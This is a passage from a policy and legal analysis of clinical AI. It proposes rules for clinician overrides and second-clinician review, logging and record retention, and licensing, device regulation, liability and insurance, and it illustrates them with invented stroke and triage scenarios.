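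The comparison with a nurse has limits. A nurse at the bedside can check the patient's toes again an hour later, while software usually has only the scan that the doctor has already seen. Nurses also rarely appeal to a doctor's superior, so people tend to listen when they do. Software can issue warnings dozens of times a week, and clinicians will stop reading them unless the standard restricts them to serious disagreements.

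### Rules for the system

When a clinician overrides the system, the clinician's decision should take effect, but the system's original finding should stay on the record unless new information changes it. If a doctor decides that a shadow is harmless, for example, the system should stop warning against that decision but keep its finding. This prevents a correct finding from being lost without giving the system control over the patient's care.

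> 1. The system must accept an override without further warning if the clinician supplies a relevant fact it lacked or asks for an earlier assessment or a low-risk test, or if a mistake is unlikely to cause serious harm. It must not change its finding merely because a clinician disagrees.
> 2. If the override could lead to death or lasting harm and the clinician has supplied no relevant new fact, the system must restate its warning once. It must state the finding, the evidence for it, the possible harm and how often similar disputed warnings have proved correct.
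> 3. If the clinician maintains the override after that warning, the system must alert a second clinician who has authority to change the decision, and tell the treating clinician that the finding is in dispute. The second clinician must examine the evidence before learning who reached which conclusion, and must reply within [10] minutes if treatment cannot wait and [7] days otherwise. The second clinician's judgment prevails.
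> 4. The system must not start, stop or block a treatment, discharge a patient, lower the urgency of a case or close it against a clinician's decision. It may decline to carry out an order itself if it has identified a contraindication, but it must say so at once so that a clinician can decide.

The thyroid lump falls under the seven-day limit. A missed cancer could cause lasting harm, but not within a week, so a colleague can review the images before anyone plans a biopsy. If the colleague also sees a harmless cyst, the first doctor has a good answer to a later claim.

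The second clinician does not know which conclusion came from the system and which from the first clinician, because automation bias or deference to a senior colleague could sway the result. Berz sees problems with two alternatives. An algorithm used to settle the dispute may miss the context, and patients asked to choose are rarely equipped to judge between a doctor and a program. The patient should still hear about a disagreement that affects the choice of treatment.

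The operator has to make these rules workable. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary on what clinicians need for real oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. A radiologist with 40 scans waiting does not have that time, even if the policy provides for it. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, adds that the people who oversee a high-risk system must have the authority and technical means to switch it off. Hospitals will find few models to copy, since only six of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, proposed governance frameworks that covered matters such as roles and escalation pathways.

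Where later tests can settle a disagreement, the operator should also find out whether the clinician or the system was right and tell the clinicians involved. It must not set a target for how often clinicians override the system, because a doctor who needs to lower their override rate has a reason to accept a doubtful output.

Those results can also settle the argument with Emanuel, one task at a time. If the system proves right in most disputes of a particular kind, after accounting for the harm each kind of mistake does, the operator could reverse the default so that the system's finding stands unless a second clinician agrees with the override. That would reduce the damage from mistaken overrides without giving the system the final word. Letting the system act without a clinician would require a trial that measured patient outcomes.

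### A scan flagged for bleeding

The scenario that the mock jurors read is a good test of the rules because a mistake in either direction can do serious harm. t-PA may kill a patient who is bleeding, but a patient with a clot blocking an artery loses brain tissue every minute without treatment. Doctors generally give t-PA only within four and a half hours of the first symptoms.

Suppose a hospital scans the heads of 1,000 emergency patients, of whom 50 have a bleed. Its radiologists find 46 of the bleeds and miss 4. The software flags 47 of the bleeds, including 3 of the 4 that the radiologists missed, but it also flags 57 patients who have no bleed and whose scans the radiologists correctly read as clear. Suppose also that a second radiologist, reviewing these 60 disputed scans, would recognise 2 of the 3 bleeds and wrongly see a bleed in 2 of the other 57 scans. All these figures are invented.

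| Who decides | Bleeds missed | Patients wrongly treated as bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 4 | 0 |
| Software alone | 3 | 57 |
| Bleed assumed if either finds one | 1 | 57 |
| Second radiologist settles disputed flags | 2 | 2 |

The software is slightly more sensitive than the radiologists, but letting it settle disagreements would be reckless. When it flags a scan that a radiologist has read as clear, the radiologist is right 57 times out of 60. Still, a 1 in 20 chance of a bleed is far too high to ignore before giving t-PA. For every 1,000 patients, sending the 60 disputed scans to a second radiologist halves the number of missed bleeds and takes five hours of work, at five minutes a scan.

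If the software raised only 5 false alarms instead of 57, it would be right in 3 of 8 disputes. A radiologist would then find it much harder to justify dismissing a flag without consulting anyone.

Suppose the patient's symptoms began at 1 pm and the scan is ready at 2 pm. The radiologist reads it without the software and records at 2.05 that there is no bleed. The software's flag appears only after that, the same order as in the German PRAIM study. The radiologist looks again and still sees nothing. If the software had mistaken a harmless calcium deposit for blood, and an older scan showed the same deposit, the radiologist could point this out and the radiologist's reading would prevail.

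In this case there is no older scan. At 2.07 the system repeats its warning, marks the suspicious spot, and shows that 1 in 20 disputed flags at this hospital has turned out to be a bleed. In the United States, marking the spot would require a product authorised for detection, not just for triage. The radiologist does not change the reading. The system alerts a second radiologist, who may be working remotely, and tells the stroke doctor that the scan is in dispute.

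The stroke doctor should wait for the second reading, which is due by 2.17. A ten-minute delay can harm a patient with a clot, but giving t-PA to a patient with a bleed could be fatal. If the second radiologist sees a bleed, the stroke doctor does not give the drug. If the second radiologist also reads the scan as clear, treatment goes ahead with no further alerts from the system. If nobody replies by 2.17, the stroke doctor looks at the marked spot and decides, because the system is not allowed to block the drug.

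If the patient had received t-PA without a second reading and turned out to have had a bleed, the radiologist would be in a weak position under Penney. The court in that case expected screeners to refer doubtful slides, and it is harder to argue that a careful radiologist could have missed a bleed when software had flagged the scan. A radiologist who sought a second opinion that also missed the bleed would have a much better defence.

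Stroke patients who receive t-PA normally have another scan about a day later. The hospital should send the result to both radiologists and the developer. A new bleed on that scan may be a side effect of the drug, so someone also has to look again at the disputed spot on the original scan.

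## What the system must record

In the stroke example, whether the first radiologist was careless depends on what happened between 2.05 and 2.17 one afternoon. A court may examine those twelve minutes years later, when nobody remembers them well and the hospital has replaced the software. The standard of care therefore has to specify what the system records and how long the operator keeps it.

### Who uses the records

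Doctors keep records mainly so that the next person who treats the patient knows what has happened. Hospitals also search them for mistakes, and courts use them as evidence. British healthcare organisations have a statutory duty of candour, which requires them to be open with patients after harm. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* points out that clinicians must justify their decisions even as the AI outputs that inform those decisions become harder to question.

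The system should write a short note in the patient's chart and keep a detailed log elsewhere, with the same encounter number on both. An emergency doctor who receives a patient from an online triage service wants to know within seconds what the patient reported and what the system advised. A safety team looking for drift needs the same details from 50,000 encounters in searchable form, and an expert witness may need the exact software version and threshold. If the operator puts all of this in the chart, clinicians will stop reading it.

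*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* offers a sensible minimum for the short note: the output the clinician reviewed, its main limitations and the clinician's interpretation.

### What one encounter should leave behind

The log should contain the patient's or parent's own words as well as the symptoms the system extracted from them. Otherwise, if a mother wrote "won't wake properly" and the system failed to record drowsiness, nobody could discover the error. For a scan, the log can link to the image in the hospital's archive, provided nobody can overwrite it there.

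Missing data matters as much as the data the system had, so the log should list the questions the patient skipped, the measurements nobody could take, and what the system assumed in their place.

In September 2026, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, published guidance telling hospitals to record which AI tools and versions were in use at a particular time. The records should include the literature that a tool refers to, especially if patients use the tool themselves. The log should also include the threshold. A clinic that kept its old threshold after updating its tuberculosis software could miss many cases, and reviewers could not tell why from the version number alone.

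The log should store both the result the system calculated and the output as it appeared on the screen. If the system calculated a 6 per cent risk but displayed only "routine", a court needs to know both. The log should also record when the clinician saw the output, because mock jurors judged a radiologist less harshly for reading the scan before using the software.

Below is a specimen entry for a triage case. Every detail is invented, including the guideline.

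| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Encounter | No. 48213, online triage service, 12 November 2026, 21.14 |
| Patient's words | "My left calf has been sore since Tuesday and I get puffed on the stairs." |
| Other inputs | Woman aged 52. Breathlessness began yesterday. Long flight on Sunday. No chest pain, no breathlessness at rest, no coughing of blood. GP record, read at 21.15: no previous clots |
| Symptoms extracted | Pain in one calf; new breathlessness on exertion |
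| Missing data | Hormone treatment: no answer, treated as "yes". Pulse and oxygen level: no device at home |
| Software and settings | Triage system 5.2.1, using another company's language model, version of 3 September 2026. Escalates at a risk of 2 per cent or more |
| Output, 21.19 | Emergency department tonight. Message to patient: "You may have a blood clot. A nurse will call you within an hour. Call an ambulance if you get chest pain or feel breathless at rest." |
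| Stated uncertainty | 6 per cent risk of a clot in the lung. In testing, 4 to 9 per cent of patients with this score had one |
| Guideline | National guideline on blood clots, edition 6, recommendation 1.4 (strong). No departure |
| Escalation | Sent 21.19. Nurse A accepted 21.42 |
| Nurse's response, 21.55 | Override: GP appointment tomorrow. Reason: "Sounds well on the phone. Probably a strain." |
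| System's reply, 21.56 | Repeated the warning once and showed that 1 in 8 similar disputed warnings had proved correct. Nurse A kept the override at 21.57 |
| Second clinician | Alerted 21.57. Dr B reviewed the evidence without knowing who had reached which conclusion. Decision at 22.04: emergency department tonight. Reason: "New breathlessness and one-sided calf pain after a long flight. Needs a scan." |
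| Patient informed | By phone, 22.08. Daughter will drive her. Arrival confirmed 23.10 |
| Outcome, added 14 November | Hospital scan showed a clot in the lung |

Suppose Dr B had agreed with the nurse and the woman had died overnight. If the record contained only the final decision, "GP appointment tomorrow", her family might blame the software. The full entry would show that the software included a question about recent travel and gave the right advice, and that Nurse A saw the warning twice without adding a new fact.

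The same entry could protect a nurse who was right. If Nurse A had written that asthma had made the woman breathless on stairs for years, and that her calf had hurt since a fall, a court could see which facts the system had lacked and judge whether they justified the nurse's decision.

### Logging rules in Europe

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help to identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, support the developer's monitoring after sale, and let operators monitor the system in use. These purposes concern product safety, and a log could arguably serve all of them without containing enough to show what happened to a particular patient.

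The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators to keep logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. This duty covers only logs under the operator's control. Developers must also keep logs for at least six months, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. A hospital whose logs are stored on a developer's servers should therefore secure access to them by contract.

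None of this applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. For the stand-alone uses that the AI Act lists, such as triage of emergency patients, they apply from 2 December 2027. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the technical standards and the arrangements for assessing products were not ready.

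The Act will apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that installs a scan reader in 2027 could therefore use it for years without any logging duty under the Act.

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic and significance of automated decisions that affect them. Berz argues that this right depends on interpretable records, since nobody can explain a triage decision without knowing what went into it. But the right mainly concerns decisions made without human involvement, so it may not help a patient whose scan a radiologist also read. The article also sets no period for keeping logs.

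### American rules and the draft Act

American federal rules have focused on information about the tool. A rule published in January 2024 required certified health-record software to let clinicians see details of the predictive tools it supplies, such as their intended use, how the developer trained them and how they performed in testing. These details would help a clinician decide how far to trust a warning, but they don't include a record of which warning the clinician received. In December 2025 the federal health department proposed dropping the requirement, so a drafter should check whether it still applies.

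Section 6(d) of ALEC's draft Clinical AI Services Act goes further. It would require a licensed company to keep a "Clinical Logic Snapshot" of every algorithm version it deploys, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the decision logic and the instructions given to the model. The company could not alter or delete a snapshot for two years, so that during an audit the state's regulator could "replay" the logic used for a particular patient.

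Replaying an encounter also needs the patient's answers or scan, which section 6(d) doesn't require the company to keep. The section is also unclear about when the two years begin. Suppose a company deploys a version in January 2027 and uses it until December 2028. If the two years run from deployment, the company could delete the snapshot a month after the version's last patient.

A larger gap is the exemption for components that the company cannot access, such as another company's general-purpose language model. In the specimen case, the operator would have to preserve the instructions and the 2 per cent threshold, but not the language model that interpreted the woman's message. If the supplier withdrew that model, nobody could replay the case. The exemption is understandable, because a small triage company can't force a large supplier to hand over its model's weights. But it removes the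 duty in many of the cases where replay would be most useful, and it gives companies no reason to choose a supplier that preserves old versions.

### How long to keep records

Two years is also short compared with the time patients have to sue. In England, an adult normally has three years from the injury, or from the date they knew or should have known that the treatment might have caused it. For a child, the three years start at 18. If a system wrongly advises parents in 2026 to keep a newborn at home, the child can normally sue until 2047. Many American states allow adults two or three years, often with extra time for injuries the patient could not have discovered sooner.

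Section 7(f) of the draft Act requires a company to plan for closure and to carry insurance for late claims that continues for the state's malpractice time limit plus one year. The insurer could therefore still be paying claims after the company had deleted the software that caused them. The closure plan must also transfer patient data to a custodian within 72 hours, but the section doesn't mention the snapshots.

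NHS Resolution warns that harm from an AI device may take several years to become clear. For example, doctors may diagnose an interval cancer almost two years after the mammogram. An operator that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the log for that mammogram long before the woman had any reason to ask for it.

Keeping records for longer also increases the risk that they will be stolen, and a detailed log of symptoms is sensitive. Text takes up little space, but keeping old software working is harder because it may depend on other programs that no longer run. A standard should not treat all of these records alike, and it can give the encounter record priority over the software.

 

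> The operator must keep the full record of each encounter for [10] years, or until the patient turns [25] if that is later. Nobody may alter an entry, and corrections and outcomes must be added as new, dated entries. The developer must keep each version of the system in working order, with its settings, for [5] years after the version's last patient. If another company supplies a model and will not preserve it, the operator must record the model's version and every input and output, and the developer must keep the answers that each version gave to a fixed set of [500] test cases. If the operator or developer closes, it must transfer these records to a custodian named in advance.

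The test cases in the third rule substitute for the missing model. They can show whether it regularly missed blood clots, but not what result it would have given for a particular patient.

### When the record is missing

A court may draw an adverse inference, which is a conclusion against a party that failed to keep or produce evidence it should have had. In an early example, *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them at trial, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

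Berz discusses a modern English case, *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, in which an employee claimed that noise at work had damaged his hearing. The employer had a duty to measure the noise but had not. Without measurements, nobody could prove how loud it had been. Because the employer had caused this gap, the court viewed the employee's evidence more favourably and the employer's with scepticism.

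*Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* shows the limits of this approach. A patient asked the court to draw a conclusion from the defendant's failure to produce a call log. The court declined because the defendant had no duty to preserve the log. It also considered how closely the missing material related to the alleged breach.

Berz argues that the same principles should apply to AI, and that a party that uses a black box may not be allowed to "hide inside it". A hospital that deletes a system's outputs, or never records how its doctors weighed them, leaves the patient unable to prove what went wrong. A court could then expect less evidence from the patient and more from the hospital, without formally reversing the burden of proof.

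This argument is convincing for records that the operator could have kept, but weaker where the only thing missing is an explanation of how a neural network reached its score. The employer in *Keefe* could have measured the noise, but a hospital that has kept every input and output, and so has lost no evidence, may still be unable to say why the network produced 6 per cent instead of 1. A court can still ask whether it was reasonable to rely on such a system, but that is a question about breach, and the answer depends on how well the hospital had tested the system.

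Patients have few other ways around the problem. English courts sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*. Berz expects this to rarely work for AI, because even a well-tested system makes mistakes and several companies may share control of it. Courts in the European Union may have more freedom to draw such inferences. Berz reads the EU Court of Justice's decision in *Sanofi Pasteur* as support for accepting circumstantial evidence when direct proof is unavailable.

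*Shawe-Lincoln* gives a drafter a good reason to put the duty to keep records in writing. Once the standard requires an operator to keep a transcript, a missing transcript can count against the operator. The court should draw inferences only about what the missing record would have shown. If the transcript in the specimen case had disappeared and the woman insisted that she had mentioned her flight, a court could reasonably believe her. It could not use the loss to infer anything about what Nurse A heard on the phone half an hour later.

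### The first NHS claims

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports on a September 2026 opinion article in the BMJ, in which Daniel Sokol wrote that NHS Resolution had received its first claims identifying the use of AI in a patient's care as a possible factor. He added that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, had received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. A claim that mentions AI does not establish that AI caused harm, and NHS Resolution says that no relevant case law has yet clarified the standard of care.

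Sokol advises doctors to have, and record, a reason for accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation other than the fact that the system produced it. For example, "the software flagged it" would be enough only if the doctor added a reason such as "the shadow has grown since the last scan". NHS Resolution similarly advises organisations to document any reasons for following or overriding a recommendation.

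It also expects patients to sue NHS organisations far more often than developers. A hospital may therefore need the developer's records to defend the output of a system it didn't design. The hospital's contract should require the developer to hand over the logs for any disputed case within a fixed number of days.

### What replay can prove

Even with the right version and the original inputs, a replay may produce a different answer. Many language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different replies. A system that looks up guidelines or patient records may also find different text the second time.

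The operator must therefore store the original output rather than rely on regenerating it. Repeated replays can still be useful. Suppose an expert runs the specimen case 200 times and the system recommends the emergency department 194 times. If the original output had told the woman to wait, the replays would suggest that this failure was uncommon, occurring about 3 per cent of the time. That would not excuse the advice she received, but it would help the developer estimate how many similar patients had been at risk.

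Replay can also test an explanation. Methods that explain an output after the fact only approximate what the model did. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, different methods can contradict each other about the same prediction, and a small change in the input can change the explanation. A language model's account of its own reasoning may be no more reliable. If the system gives the woman's flight as the reason it recommended hospital, an expert can remove the flight from the inputs and rerun the case. If the recommendation and the risk score stay the same, the flight was probably not the reason, or at least not the only one.

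When the system generates an explanation for an escalation, the log should label it as generated text and keep it separate from facts that an auditor can check, such as the questions the system asked and the threshold it applied. If a fixed rule triggered the escalation, the log should name the rule.

### The cost of recording reasons

Software can fill in most of the record. In the specimen case, the two clinicians typed 21 words between them. But even brief typing adds up over many cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that nurses at a triage service override 300 recommendations a week and spend two minutes writing a reason for each. That would take ten hours a week. If only 20 of those overrides could lead to serious harm, nurses could type reasons for just those, which would take 40 minutes. For the other 280, they could choose a reason from a short list, which at five seconds each would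 take about 23 minutes. The list should not include "clinical judgment", because busy nurses will choose it by default.

The extra paperwork that Toro-Tobon describes may also discourage overrides that would have helped the patient. If accepting the output takes one click and rejecting it takes a paragraph, some doctors will accept advice they think is wrong. A written override can also become evidence against the doctor who made it. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported research that found doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

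The standard should require as much effort to agree with the system as to disagree with it. For decisions that could cause death or lasting harm, the clinician could write a one-line assessment before seeing the output, and add to it only if the output raises something new. There is little evidence that this makes decisions more accurate, but agreeing with the system would no longer save work.

The system must automatically record the time of each output, view and decision. If a mistake could cause death or lasting harm, the clinician must give a reason in their own words, whether they accept or override the output. In other cases, the clinician may choose a reason from a list. For each disputed warning, the record must include how often similar warnings had proved correct by that date.

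The last sentence of the clause gives a court the error rates it needs to judge the doctor fairly.

Recorded reasons also make override rates easier to interpret. A rate near zero may mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking it, and a high rate may mean careful review or fatigue. To check whether the paperwork deters good overrides, the operator can have a panel review random samples of outputs accepted before and after clinicians are required to record reasons. If clinicians accept more wrong advice afterwards, the operator should shorten the form.

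## Who enforces the standard and when it is revised

Someone must have the power to stop a hospital from using a system that misses heart attacks, because the hospital can keep perfect logs and still use it. A written standard becomes enforceable when a licensing body, device regulator, court or insurer relies on it.

| Route | Who can act | Usual evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Licensing body | Tests, supervised cases, complaints | Restrict, suspend or revoke the licence |
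| Device regulation | FDA or its foreign counterparts | Developer's studies, incident reports | Refuse authorisation or have the product withdrawn |
| Negligence | Injured patient | Records of one case, expert testimony | Damages from a clinician or operator |
| Product liability | Injured patient | A defect in the product | Damages from the developer |
| Insurance | Insurer | Past claims, the applicant's answers | Raise the price, exclude AI or refuse cover |

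Regulators can stop a system before it harms more patients, but they rarely compensate those already harmed. Courts mostly compensate injured patients rather than prevent further harm, so a drafter needs both to enforce the standard.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

Bressman and colleagues proposed in 2025 that regulators license generative AI much as they license doctors and nurse practitioners. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania institute where Bressman is a fellow, a system would first pass tests of defined skills and then work under supervision in an accredited health system, as a new doctor does in a residency. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow. The developer would run updated tests on the system every year, and a licensing board could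 order a correction, put the system on probation or revoke its licence.

Under the proposal, developers would be liable for low-risk functions that the system performs with more autonomy. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for higher-risk functions. Clinicians would therefore be liable for the most dangerous outputs, which is the burden Toro-Tobon objects to.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a similar plan in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI system would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. In Bergman's example, a rural clinic that has lost its doctors gets a system licensed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe. The licence would need renewal every year or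 two. A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would issue certifications that bind the states.

The examination is the weaker part of this plan because its questions supply the facts, and Chen and colleagues found that models do much worse when they have to ask for the facts than when they receive the whole case. The supervised period tests more, but it has to be long. If 3 in every 100 visits are emergencies, a clinic needs 10,000 visits to see 300 of them, which would take about a year at 40 visits a working day.

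Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, objects to treating these systems as clinicians. An AI agent is "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people in a day than any clinician, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026). The American Medical Association (AMA) uses "licensure" in its framework but defines it as permission to operate in a defined clinical capacity, not to practise medicine. That definition seems right. Licensing a function has no disadvantage for a drafter and avoids suggesting that a system competent at one task is competent at another.

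### The draft Clinical AI Services Act

The draft ALEC circulates comes from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. The institute argues that licensing gives patients recourse that unregulated consumer apps do not, and gives investors clear rules. The institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) contains the August version of the draft.

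A new company gets a provisional licence, normally for two years, during which the regulator may limit its location, number of patients or functions. If the system meets the benchmarks, the company gets a full licence. The company must carry malpractice insurance and name a physician as medical director to oversee safety and escalation. The company is liable for the system's outputs, but the director is not automatically liable. Under section 8(d), the company owes a professional duty to any patient who reasonably relies on its service. This would settle whether licensed companies owe a duty in cases like Scott Winters's.

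Other provisions weaken this protection. The limits on location and patient numbers do not apply to patients who consent, have a physician's referral, and meet a further condition, such as living in an area short of doctors or having several chronic illnesses. A company could therefore treat large numbers of the sickest patients during what is meant to be a small trial. If the regulator misses its deadline for a decision, usually 90 days, a company that swears it meets the minimum requirements automatically receives a provisional licence for up to 90 days. That licence could cover an unsupervised system that no official has finished assessing.

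The insurance may also be too small. The draft gives $1 million per claim and $3 million in total as an example of adequate cover. Three claims at the maximum would use up the total, and one software flaw can injure patients at every site that runs the software. The draft says that cover should reflect the number of patients but gives no formula. The company must also post a bond, which can be as small as $50,000.

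The rule-making provision is the worst one for a standard that has to change with the evidence. The regulator needs the agreement of six of the nine members of an advisory board to adopt a benchmark that materially restricts what licensed companies do, so four members can block it. Relaxing a benchmark needs no such vote. The annual reports need only show that a system still meets the benchmarks set when it was licensed. A system licensed in 2027 could satisfy them in 2035 while missing cases that every competing system catches. The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* was better on this point because it used the benchmarks in force at the company's most recent licensing.

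No state appears to have enacted a version. Iowa House lawmakers advanced theirs in March 2026 over the objections of a physicians' group, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). But Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *State of Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2026) lists it among bills that lawmakers considered but did not pass. Idaho's bill went to a committee the day it was introduced and never came to a vote, as FastDemocracy's *H 945* (2026) shows. The institute posted a revised model in September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), so other states may still take it up.

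### Utah's alternative

In November 2026 Utah's AI office posted draft legislation that would change who is liable. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft distinguishes AI systems by whether a licensed provider evaluates each output before it reaches the patient, with authority to reject it. Checking a sample does not count, nor does review by someone with too many outputs to judge each one. A system that acts without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, and the agreement could not waive malpractice liability.

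A clinician who acts on an AI system's wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard of care. The patient could rebut that presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. Hospitals and developers would not get this protection. If the system acts before anyone reviews its output, whoever controls it could be sued as a healthcare provider. If several parties control it, the patient could recover the full amount from any one of them.

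This approach is better than the Cicero draft's because it moves liability towards those who can correct the software. But the presumption covers a clinician who accepts a wrong output, with apparently no equivalent for one who rejects an output that turns out to be right. Mock jurors were also harsher on clinicians who disagreed with a correct output. In the earlier of the two mock-jury studies, 56.3 per cent sided with the patient when a radiologist missed a brain bleed without AI, and 72.9 per cent did when AI had flagged it. The presumption and jurors' attitudes together give doctors a legal reason to agree with the software. The presumption should also protect a clinician who overrides the system for a recorded clinical reason.

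### Small firms and fifty sets of rules

Critics of licensing often object that it favours large firms. A start-up can afford a $50,000 bond, but it may not be able to follow the 100,000 patients needed to prove a very low miss rate. Small companies should still have to provide as much evidence as large ones, since a missed embolism is equally dangerous whoever wrote the software. A public body could help them do so by maintaining a hidden set of test cases and organising trials in which several developers share the cost. The fees developers pay could also rise with their revenue.

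Fragmented regulation is a harder problem. State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law across 22 states by the end of July (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). Maine bars mental health professionals from using AI to make treatment decisions (Holland & Knight, 2026). Texas allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they tell the patient and meet other conditions, according to the AMA. Agencies within a state can also disagree about who is in charge, as they did in Utah. Hooper, Lundy & Bookman (2026) expect that similar disputes may arise in Arizona, Delaware and Texas.

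Bergman proposes that a federal office certify competence while the states control scope of practice, supervision and enforcement. This division is sensible because a system can read a scan equally well in every state, while the supply of doctors to check its readings varies. It would need an act of Congress, since an executive order alone cannot override state law. The Cicero draft would instead require a state to license a company that another state has already authorised, unless the other state's rules are materially less protective or another exception applies. This avoids repeated testing but encourages companies to start with the least demanding regulator.

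### What device regulation leaves out

A state licence would not replace FDA authorisation. The Cicero draft describes clinical AI as a professional service rather than a device, but a state cannot exempt a product from federal law, and the draft disclaims any authority to do so.

The FDA can regulate only software that is legally a medical device, as Bettelheim (2026) points out in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. Since 2016 federal law has excluded some decision-support software from that definition. The exclusion covers software for health professionals that does not analyse images or signals and that shows the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional can review them independently. In January 2026 FDA guidance also relaxed the agency's policy on software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

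Software that reads scans is therefore still a device. A program that quotes guidelines to a doctor may not be a device, and if it isn't, the FDA will not check whether it changes a guideline's "consider" to "do". The exclusion does not cover software for patients, but the FDA has long chosen not to enforce its device rules against simple symptom checklists that advise people when to see a doctor. So the triage systems that most need a written standard may get the least federal scrutiny.

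Authorisation may also affect lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks most claims under state law that a device was unsafe. Most AI devices reach the market by a less demanding route, which requires similarity to an existing product and generally does not block such claims.

Operators will soon have less information to fill these gaps because the federal rule requiring disclosure about predictive tools in health-record software ends on 28 December 2026. Utah's draft would require hospitals to obtain the same information before deploying a tool. Operators elsewhere should require it in their contracts.

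### Suing the hospital or the developer

In a negligence claim against a hospital, the court uses the written standard to judge what the operator should have done when it chose, installed and monitored the system. In a product liability claim, the patient has to show that the product was defective. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and a patient who challenges the design usually has to identify a reasonable, safer alternative.

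Contracts can make it harder to recover damages from a developer. Bettelheim describes an Alabama case over a death involving a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final decisions to doctors. Some contracts also contain indemnification clauses, under which one party agrees to cover the other's losses. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's liability brief targets such clauses. A standard should not let a developer shift responsibility for a design flaw to a clinician who could not have found it.

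The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient who sues a developer under the directive must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but need not prove that the developer was careless. Once the patient has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

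If a triage system in France tells a man with chest pain to wait and he dies, his family could ask the court to order disclosure of the log, the software version and the test results for similar patients. They would still face the difficulty that even a sound system misses some emergencies. Under the directive, the court would judge the system by the safety people are entitled to expect, and a published standard of care would be a much better guide to that than the developer's marketing.

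Under the directive, a developer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses that defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. English law still relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and it is uncertain whether that act covers software sold on its own.

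### Insurers and safe harbours

An insurer can enforce a standard without any new law by refusing to cover operators that ignore it. A policy might require the operator to stay within the intended use, keep its logs and install safety updates. So far, some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Malpractice policies are separate, so an operator should check both kinds for AI exclusions.

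The AMA wants the law to require developers to carry adequate insurance. It also wants legislation to shield physicians from liability when an AI system they used as intended injures a patient. This would be a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who meet stated conditions.

American states have tried safe harbours based on guidelines. In the 1990s Maine let doctors in four specialties defend themselves by showing they had followed listed guidelines, and barred patients from using the same guidelines against them. Defendants rarely used the defence, and the project had no clear effect on claims. Allen Kachalia and colleagues later reviewed 266 malpractice claims in Oregon and estimated that a safe harbour would have changed the result in the doctor's favour in about 1 per cent of them. Few claims involved a guideline that applied to the patient and settled the dispute.

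These results slightly ease the concern that a guideline defence would leave patients without compensation. They are of little use in judging the Cicero draft's cap, which would apply to any successful claim large enough to exceed it. The draft limits non-economic damages, such as those for pain, for companies with provisional licences that substantially comply with the act and its consent rules. The cap does not cover gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Each state would set the amount, and Iowa's bill used the state's existing malpractice cap.

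Such a cap takes most from people with low earnings. Suppose two patients die after the same error and each family suffers $900,000 in non-economic harm. One patient was retired, with an economic loss of $50,000, and the other was an engineer, with a loss of $2 million. With a cap of $250,000, the retired patient's family would recover 32 per cent of its losses and the engineer's 78 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

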